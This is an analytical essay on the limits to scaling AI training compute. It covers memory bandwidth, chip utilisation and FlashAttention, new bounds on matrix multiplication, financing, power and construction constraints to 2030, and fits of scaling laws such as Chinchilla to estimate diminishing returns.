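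Running a trained model uses the chip much less fully. To produce the next word for one user, the chip reads every parameter from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is two FLOP for every two bytes read, or 1 FLOP per byte, so a B300 runs at less than half a per cent of its peak. If the chip serves 20 users at once, it uses each parameter it fetches 20 times, and utilisation rises to about 7 per cent. Reaching the peak would take some 280 users. These estimates are optimistic, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's text so far, known as the key-value cache. In long conversations, reading the caches can take more time than reading the parameters. Dettmers considers moving these caches efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

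A larger cache, the memory on the processor itself, would help, but signals take longer to cross it. Dettmers points out that a processor's several levels of cache use the same kind of circuit, and that the larger ones are slower only because of this distance. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of moving data, so memory takes up a growing share of the chip. He argues that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 FLOP/s, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

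Stacked memory, usually called high-bandwidth memory, has done the most to ease the limit on memory bandwidth. Manufacturers pile memory chips on top of one another and place the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the top bandwidth of its data-centre GPUs rose from 333 to 732 billion bytes per second. The bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs with stacked memory has since grown by about 27 per cent a year, although Dettmers lists stacked memory among the one-off features. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which is almost three times that of the B300.

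But it is expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles in nine years and takes about sixty to grow a hundredfold. For work limited by memory bandwidth, which includes much of the work of answering users, Dettmers's claim is close to the truth. The only further improvements he expects are better stacked memory, cheaper packaging and better racks, the cabinets that each link dozens of GPUs. He thinks the gains from racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

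Lower precision has partly eased the bandwidth problem, because a 4-bit number takes a quarter of the bandwidth of a 16-bit one. This relief will end when precision can no longer be halved.

### How much speed software leaves unused

Dan Fu's answer to Dettmers is that developers underuse their chips. According to Together AI, Fu puts utilisation at about 20 per cent for leading training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often below 10 per cent when trained models answer users. When the two men appeared together on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed how moving data limits performance, and Fu stressed how much performance programmers still leave unused. Their positions overlap, since waiting for data is one of the main reasons that performance goes unused.

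If a training run uses 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, better software could make it at most five times faster (1 ÷ 0.2) on the same chip at the same precision. Nobody gets near 100 per cent on a whole training run, but reaching 50 per cent would make it 2.5 times faster.

The 20 per cent figure also partly depends on which peak is used. Meta reported that its largest Llama 4 model trained at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, using 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 GPUs. That is 20 per cent of an H100's 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion. It would be 39 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, close to the 40 per cent or so that Meta reached with Llama 3, which it trained at 16 bits. The move to 8 bits doubled the peak but left the training speed per GPU roughly unchanged. The two runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows why gains in peak speed and gains in utilisation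 are hard to count separately. Some of the headroom Fu sees is an earlier hardware gain that software does not yet use.

Fu also wants to train with 4-bit numbers, which doubles the B200's peak speed again. A run that now reaches 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak could become ten times as fast at full utilisation, or five times as fast at 50 per cent. The B300 has extra 4-bit circuits, which raise these figures to about 15 and 8. The order-of-magnitude gain that Fu promises is therefore possible in theory, but it requires networks that train well at 4 bits and software better than anyone has yet written for a whole run.

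Low-level code can recover a good deal of the chip performance that software leaves unused. The clearest example is FlashAttention, a series of kernels that Tri Dao and colleagues began in 2022. Attention is the step in which a transformer compares every word of a text with every other word. For a text of 8,192 words, this produces a table of 67 million scores. A simple program writes the table to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads them again to combine the words. Each of these four transfers moves about 134 million bytes at 16 bits per value, and a model repeats the process dozens of times in every layer.

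FlashAttention never writes the whole table to off-chip memory. It loads a small tile of words into the memory on the processor, computes their scores and uses them immediately. Each weight depends on the sum over a whole row of the table, which hasn't been fully computed yet, so the program keeps a running total and corrects the earlier results whenever the total changes. The answer is the same as before apart from rounding, but far less data moves to and from off-chip memory. Later versions also load the next tile while the Tensor Cores are still multiplying the previous one.

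Programmers have had to redo this kind of tuning for new chips. The second version used only about 35 per cent of an H100's peak, and the third, written for that chip in 2024, reached 75 per cent. Blackwell then doubled the speed of the Tensor Cores but not of the circuits that compute exponentials, which attention also needs. For the fourth version, published in 2026, the programmers moved some of the exponentials to ordinary cores, which approximate them with multiplications and additions. This version reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 71 per cent of peak. It was up to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton, a language whose compiler handles much of the low-level work, and up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own hand-tuned library.

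Both comparisons bear on Chau's view that the easy gains from low-level software were gone by 2023. The gain over the best existing code was modest, as he would expect. But each generation of chips reopens the gap between what the hardware can do and how much of that software uses, so programmers have to keep optimizing, even if much of their work only reaches speeds the new chips already allowed.

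A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the job. If attention takes 30 per cent of the running time and becomes 2.7 times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.23 times as fast. A training run can therefore average 20 per cent of peak even though it contains kernels that run at 70 per cent. The rest of the time goes to smaller steps that wait for memory, GPUs that wait for one another's results, and restarts after failures. Software can also reduce the losses between GPUs. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Its engineers rearranged the work to make up for much of the missing bandwidth.

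As long as memory limits how fast models can answer users, most of the 20-fold gap between 5 per cent and full utilisation is out of reach. Serving more users at once helps, but Dettmers notes that large models currently run efficiently only for companies with very many users. He expects better software to bring the same efficiency to small operators, which would benefit more people but wouldn't raise the maximum efficiency.

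Fu also argues that the models of late 2025 had mostly been trained on older chips, because large clusters of the newest GPUs were barely in use. Epoch AI's sales figures support this, since Blackwell chips became the majority of spending only in early 2025 and companies need time to install what they buy. Part of the hardware gain up to 2025 had therefore not yet shown up in finished models.

### Faster matrix multiplication in theory

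All of this takes the number of multiplications as given, but mathematicians have known since 1969 that it can be reduced. The ordinary method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found that cutting each matrix into four blocks makes it possible to use seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using the same method for each block multiplication, and for the smaller ones within it, reduces the total to about n^2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, and many researchers expected it to be 2.

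In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, and other researchers have since proved the same bound in other ways. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains both results and adds that the exact exponent would not change practical computing. This is because running time also depends on the constant in front of the power. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turns OpenAI's first argument for the upper bound into an explicit method, and calls the method "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. The method packs many polynomial multiplications into slightly fewer, such as 12 into 10, and repeats this in many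 variables and over many rounds. Even with unlimited repetition, packing 12 into 10 only brings the exponent down to about 2.37, hardly better than the record before 2026. Getting close to 9/4 takes much larger packings.

Even if the constant were only a million, the new method would beat the ordinary one when n^(3/4) exceeds a million, where n is the number of rows in the matrix. That requires more than 100 million rows, and the matrices in today's networks have thousands or tens of thousands. Storing one matrix that large at 16 bits per entry would take 20 million gigabytes, and a B300 has 270 gigabytes of memory.

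Strassen's method does work at those sizes, but one round saves at most an eighth of the multiplications and adds 18 additions of blocks. Each addition of two 16-bit numbers moves six bytes for one FLOP, while a B300 needs about 280 FLOP per byte to stay busy. The method therefore saves arithmetic, which the chip has ample capacity for, but adds memory traffic.

The exact exponent doesn't show that current practice is near a limit, either. According to Maier, the November paper also states that, for every n, matrices with n rows require at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million, while the ordinary method uses a trillion.

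## How long spending on compute can keep growing

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 times, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fivefold rate. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which xAI carried out in 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies have disclosed little about their training since then. If the trend has held, one of them has by now trained a model with about ten times as much compute.

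Better chips account for the smaller part of this fivefold annual growth. Their price-performance improves by about 1.49 times a year, so the remaining factor of about 3.4 (5 ÷ 1.49) has to come from more chips and longer runs. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year.

At that pace, spending would grow nearly 200,000-fold in ten years. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. Ten more years of such growth would raise that to about $90 trillion, most of what the world economy now produces in a year. Growth in spending must therefore slow, but there is disagreement about when.

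### A forecast from 2022

In a 2022 report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser expected growth in training compute to slow almost at once. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. But they argued that training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs caused congestion among processors that was hard to manage. They thought the field almost certainly could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the pace, and they said the slowdown might already have begun.

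Growth of 600,000 times in eight years averages 5.3 times a year, and the rate has barely changed since 2020, at about 5. Lohn and Musser's prediction of a slowdown holds up better against OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, because nobody has kept up that pace. But companies were able to pay to overcome the obstacles Lohn and Musser named. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 GPUs in 2022, and two years later the leading labs used about 100,000 faster ones. ChatGPT came out ten months after the CSET report and gave investors a reason to fund this spending.

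### Money and revenue

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives figures for the financial limit. Nesov compares training systems, meaning all the chips available for one run plus their buildings, network and power supply.

| Year | Training system | FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
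| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | – | $770 billion |

The speed of these systems grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year and their cost by a factor of about 2.35. Nesov considered a $140 billion system borderline plausible and thought a $770 billion one was probably impossible unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success. Once funding stops growing, speed can grow only as fast as price-performance, which improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Speed would increase about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

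One commenter replied that competition could shrink Nvidia's profit margin. Nesov answered that even cutting a system's cost by 60 per cent would save less than 3 of those 22 years. Another commenter counted silicon instead of dollars and expected long-run growth of 1.56 times a year, which shortens the wait to about 17 years. Neither objection changes the estimate much. Nesov's condition about commercial success matters more, and the evidence on it has changed a good deal since 2025.

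*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion a year by August. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. As long as revenue grows that fast, spending on training can grow 3.4-fold a year without taking a larger share of it.

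The sums Nesov worried about also look smaller when a lab spreads them over several years. Anthropic leases some of its chips for five years. Spread over five years, the $140 billion system projected for 2028 would cost $28 billion a year before interest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so one company could already afford that system. The $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, 1.5 times the August revenue of both companies together. They could afford it if their revenue tripled each year for two more years.

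It is much less certain that revenue will triple two more times. You and Bye suggest that the growth of 2026 may be a one-off surge that began when coding agents became widely useful, like the surge that ChatGPT set off in 2023, which then subsided. They also calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so growth must either slow before then or transform the economy. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 144 per cent in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company returned to an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

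Investors have so far been willing to lend before revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $35 billion of this was for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest guaranteed part of the debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on a smaller part without the guarantee. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

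That seems right for the next year or two, but the guarantors, Broadcom and Google, both profit from Anthropic's purchases, so a fall in AI revenue would weaken them as well as the borrower. Google's parent is also one of five large technology companies whose combined investment was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output.

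### Chips, memory and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by the yearly gain in computing power per dollar implies that spending on chips has grown about 70 per cent a year. The computing power used in training runs has grown twice as fast as this supply, which is possible only because the leading labs keep taking a larger share of it.

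The leading labs' share of the world's AI compute can still grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If two labs start with a combined 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For that total to quadruple every year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

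Manufacturing also limits how fast compute can grow. A commenter on Nesov's post estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5 to 10 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Output was held back by a shortage of memory and of capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. By 2026, memory made up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent two years earlier. Output can still rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of two million H100s, twice as much as in the quarter before. TSMC made only one to two million H100s in all of 2024.

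According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the amount of text that the world's chips can process for users grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for it seems to grow about tenfold. Rental prices for GPUs rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. A shortage like this raises the cost of a training run, because the lab pays more for each chip and gives up the revenue the chip would have earned by serving customers.

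Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place soon enough. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. The world's AI chips already draw about as much power as New York State. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of about $7 trillion, and concludes that capital is the main bottleneck.

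### Construction time

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that compute would slow down before any of these resources ran out, because each step takes longer to build than the last. It estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at different scales:

| Main obstacle | Investment by one lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
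| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Re-equipping a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending on compute adds roughly a year to lead times. The argument also assumes that investors proceed in steps. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn, so investors pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times make each wait longer. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push that to around 2035.

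So far investors have not waited. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic has made commitments years before it expects the revenue to cover them. Companies can also build faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

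The essay's argument about construction lead times has held up better. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, as listed in the table. The largest site now, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until the second half of 2027. If revenue disappointed and investors started to wait for results, the lead times would matter as much as the essay claimed.

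### The longest useful run

Labs have also got more compute by training for longer. Run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Runs longer than that aren't worthwhile because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods.

Suppose a lab has a fixed release date for a model, and each year it waits to start training lets it use chips and methods that are together g times as good. The result of training for L years is then proportional to L ÷ g^L, which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. If chips become 1.5 times as good each year and methods 3 times as good, g is 4.5 and the best training length is eight months.

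Nesov assumed training runs of three and a half months, so extending them to nine months would multiply training compute by about 2.6 at most. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, unless labs buy chips faster to compensate.

### What remains by 2030

Chip sales give a rough idea of how large a run could be in 2030. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the power of about 20 million H100s, two-thirds of them in that year. Assume that sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, and that in 2030 one lab uses 5 per cent of the world's chips for six months at 40 per cent utilisation. That would be a fifth of the chips of a lab that controlled a quarter of the total. If each year's new chips need a quarter less electricity for the same work, as OpenAI's figures suggest, the possibilities look like this:

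| World spending on AI chips | Stock at end of 2029, in millions of H100s | Power needed | Largest run compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 170 | 100 GW | 110 times |
| Stays flat after 2026 | 290 | 155 GW | 180 times |
| Stays flat after 2027 | 445 | 230 GW | 280 times |
| Grows 70 per cent a year throughout | 865 | 390 GW | 550 times |

Even the first row gives a hundredfold increase, because chips accumulate for years after spending stops growing. The scenario in the last row needs two and a half times the electricity that McKinsey projects for all data centres. Staying on the fivefold trend would require a training run about 3,000 times as large as Grok 4's. Even in the last row, that run would occupy nearly 30 per cent of the world's AI chips for half a year. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts of a 125-fold increase by 2030 without hard limits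 in energy, chips or data. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts 100 to 400 times the compute of the best models then deployed, followed by a plateau in funding.

By about 2030, the largest training run could therefore reasonably use two to three orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4, with the lower half of that range more likely. Labs may already have covered up to one order of magnitude in undisclosed runs. Revenue determines how many chips the world buys, and power and construction time limit how many of them it can switch on. The share of that compute that one lab will commit to a single run matters just as much. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent adds about as much compute as 70 per cent spending growth in 2028 and 2029 would, compared with flat spending.

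## How much compute each further unit of accuracy costs

Another hundredfold increase in training compute matters only if models improve with it. To estimate the improvement in advance, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure the loss of each one and fit a formula to the results. The usual formulas are power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

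y = k ÷ x^p

In a power law, y is proportional to x^−p, so multiplying x by a given factor divides y by the same number wherever x starts. If p is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in x divides y by 10, whether x goes from 1 to 100 or from a million to 100 million. If p is 0.15, the same increase only halves y. A second halving takes 10,000 times the original x, and a third takes a million times. On a chart where both axes rise in factors of ten, a power law is a straight line with slope −p, which makes it easy to overlook how much more x each halving takes.

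### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many different words can follow most sentences. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model DeepMind trained to test its findings.

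Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. With a fixed budget, a lab that doubles the size of its model has to halve the amount of text. To find the best split, replace D with C/6N and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both fall by the same factor. To divide both by k, the lab needs k^(1/α) times as many parameters and k^(1/β) times as many tokens. The compute grows by the product of the two, so

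reducible loss = K ÷ C^κ, where 1/κ = 1/α + 1/β

and K is a constant. With the published values, 1/κ is 2.94 + 3.57 = 6.51, which makes κ about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times as many parameters, 11.9 times as many tokens and 91 times as much compute. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore reduces it to 49 per cent of its earlier value.

The published constants are rounded, which hardly changes κ but shifts the predicted losses. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) report more precise values from the original paper's source files, of E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train. With the precise values and the best split of that budget, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.225 and a total loss of 1.92. With a hundred times as much compute, the reducible loss falls to 0.11 and the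 total to 1.80, only 6 per cent lower. The geometric mean of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.7 to 16.5 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for a perfect predictor.

Halving the reducible loss also requires the lab to find about 12 times as much text. If it used the same text and spent the whole hundredfold increase in compute on a larger model, the reducible loss would fall only to 0.144, and even an infinitely large model could not bring it below 0.122.

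### How far the answer depends on the fit

Besiroglu and colleagues also recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula, getting α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had fitted the formula to DeepMind's results for a different collection of web text, with α and β both set to 0.353. The older law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) has no floor E, so its exponent applies to the total loss.

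| Fit | Exponent for compute | Loss left after a hundredfold increase | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 49% of reducible loss | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 44% of reducible loss | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.176 | 44% of reducible loss | 51 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | 79% of total loss | 1,000,000 times |

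The 2024 refit has a better exponent than the original fit but gives a smaller drop in total loss, because its higher floor leaves less loss to remove. At Gopher's compute budget, the refit's reducible loss is 0.157, and a hundredfold increase in compute removes 0.088 of that. With the precise original constants, the same increase removes 0.115.

The refit is more reliable because DeepMind has confirmed an error in the original. Its fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same mistake produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that describes how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer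 than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) separately reconstructed the data from the published charts and also found that the interval should be more than forty times as wide. It confirmed the main finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

Kaplan and colleagues' law differs partly because they recommended a different split of compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to reproducing their result by copying details of their set-up, such as how quickly the training steps shrink and which parameters count towards model size. In DeepMind's test of the newer advice, Chinchilla used the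 same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text, and did better on a wide range of tasks.

Most of the remaining difference arises because Kaplan and colleagues' law has no floor. Around 10^20 FLOP, within the range they tested, the Chinchilla formula also has total loss falling with an exponent of about 0.05. At Gopher's budget, the floor makes up most of the loss, and the exponent for total loss falls to 0.018. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their law had to fail eventually because language is never fully predictable. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much.

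Even a correctly fitted formula can leave the compute needed to reach a distant target very uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread arose because the standard method did not find the best fit, but in one artificial dataset, two curves both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. The claim that a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss is therefore much more reliable as a description of past models than as a forecast for the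 next ones.

### The cost of fewer errors

Loss is an abstract measure, and most users care more about how often a model is wrong. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) studied how much compute it takes to reduce errors, using results from 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in text).

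"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" derives a theoretical minimum for the compute needed to divide a model's error by k. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so this takes at least k² times as much data. Neural networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow by k² too. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of at least k⁴. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times as much compute, and a tenfold reduction takes at least 10,000 times as much. The Chinchilla formula gives the same minimum if α and β are both one half, the values that Hoffmann and colleagues took from theory. Their fitted values give a power of 6.5 instead of 4, and the 2024 refit gives 5.6.

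A small simulation by Thompson and colleagues shows why flexible models need so much computation. Only 10 of the 1,000 variables in the data affected the outcome. A model restricted to those 10 needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500 examples. Adding a penalty for using many variables reduced this to 175 examples but saved much less computation. Deep learning similarly doesn't need an expert to choose the relevant variables, but it needs more computation as a result.

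The costs they found in practice were well above the minimum:

| Task | Compute grows with this power of the improvement | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | 210 times |
| Image classification, counted in operations | 9 | 510 times |
| Image classification, counted in hardware and time | 14 | 16,000 times |
| Object detection, named entities and translation | about 50 | 10^15 times |

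The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent of 9 runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error even once could take anywhere from 130 to 15,000 times as much compute. The exponent of 50 is less reliable still, because it comes from an almost flat trend line, where a small error in the slope changes the exponent enormously. The papers also used different methods, so the trend mixes the effects of more compute and better ideas.

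Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues extended the image-classification trend in a later magazine article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), to an error of 5 per cent on ImageNet, which they expected by 2025 if progress continued at its recent pace. Training such a system would take 10^28 FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They didn't expect anyone to do this, and argued that researchers would have to find cheaper methods or accept much slower progress.

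Researchers did find methods that needed less compute. Google's CoCa model reached an error of 9 per cent after about five days of training on 2,048 TPUv4 chips (*CoCa*, 2022). That is at most 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at peak speed throughout. On a ninth-power curve through the $100 billion projection, that error should have taken at least 200 times as much compute. CoCa learned from captions as well as labels and used far more images than the ImageNet contest provides, so it wasn't on the old curve.

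The 5 per cent target was also a poor one. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet test images and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. A system that recognised every object correctly would therefore have an error rate of at least 12 per cent against those labels. To do better, as CoCa did, a model has to match some of the mistakes. Wrong labels act like the floor in the Chinchilla formula, but Thompson and colleagues fitted a curve without one, so they probably overestimate how much compute real improvements need.

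### Whether the returns are poor

Many people took OpenAI's 2018 estimate of how fast training compute was growing as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner. In 2019, Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that it could equally be a sign that such AI would arrive later. People had already seen how much AI had improved. If that improvement had taken more compute than they thought, each unit of compute had achieved less, and the growth in compute would also be harder to sustain. Garfinkel noted that in drug research, people treat fast-rising spending with steady results as a reason for concern.

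In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord made this case in more detail. Charts of scaling laws look impressive because both axes are logarithmic. In the 2020 law, total loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows with the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord adds that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged, because they reduce the compute needed for every level of accuracy by the same factor.

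The 20th power overstates the problem, because it is based on total loss, which includes the unpredictability of language as well as the model's inaccuracy. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that adding a string of random tokens to every test passage would raise total loss by a constant amount without making the model any worse. They suggested that reducible loss, the part above the floor set by that unpredictability, would be more meaningful, and for reducible loss the power is about 6. Ord also takes the bend in DeepMind's curve as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law, but a floor is enough to produce such a bend. His main point still holds, because even at the sixth power, a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes a million times as much compute.

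The usual reply is that compute has been growing exponentially, so a power law still gives steady progress. If compute grows by a factor g each year, reducible loss falls by a factor of g^κ each year. At the recent growth of five times a year and with κ at 0.154, it falls 22 per cent a year and halves every 2.8 years. This is compatible with Ord's view, since he accepts that progress per year has been impressive and objects only to the progress per dollar. But the pace then depends entirely on growth in compute. If compute grew only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.5 times a year, the halving time would rise to 11 years.

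A constant percentage reduction also means that each absolute reduction in loss is smaller than the last. By the original formula, a hundredfold increase in compute from Gopher's budget lowers the loss by 0.115. The same increase from a budget a thousand times larger than Gopher's, which is close to Grok 4's, lowers it by only 0.039. Whether that counts as steady progress depends on how useful these smaller reductions are.

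### Repeated doublings of efficiency

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, works out what happens when the resources spent each year stay fixed. Lu separates the arithmetic that a scaling law refers to, called logical compute, from the energy needed to carry it out. The ratio between them is efficiency, which improves with better chips, lower precision, better software and networks that skip unnecessary work. If efficiency doubles r times a year, the logical compute accumulated after t years is

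C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(rt) − 1) ÷ (r × ln 2))

where C₀ is one year's worth at the starting efficiency. Reducible loss then falls in proportion to C(t)^−κ. With κ at 0.154, the formula gives these shares of the starting reducible loss:

| How often efficiency doubles | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69% | 63% |
| Every two years | 50% | 29% |
| Every 16 months | 41% | 18% |

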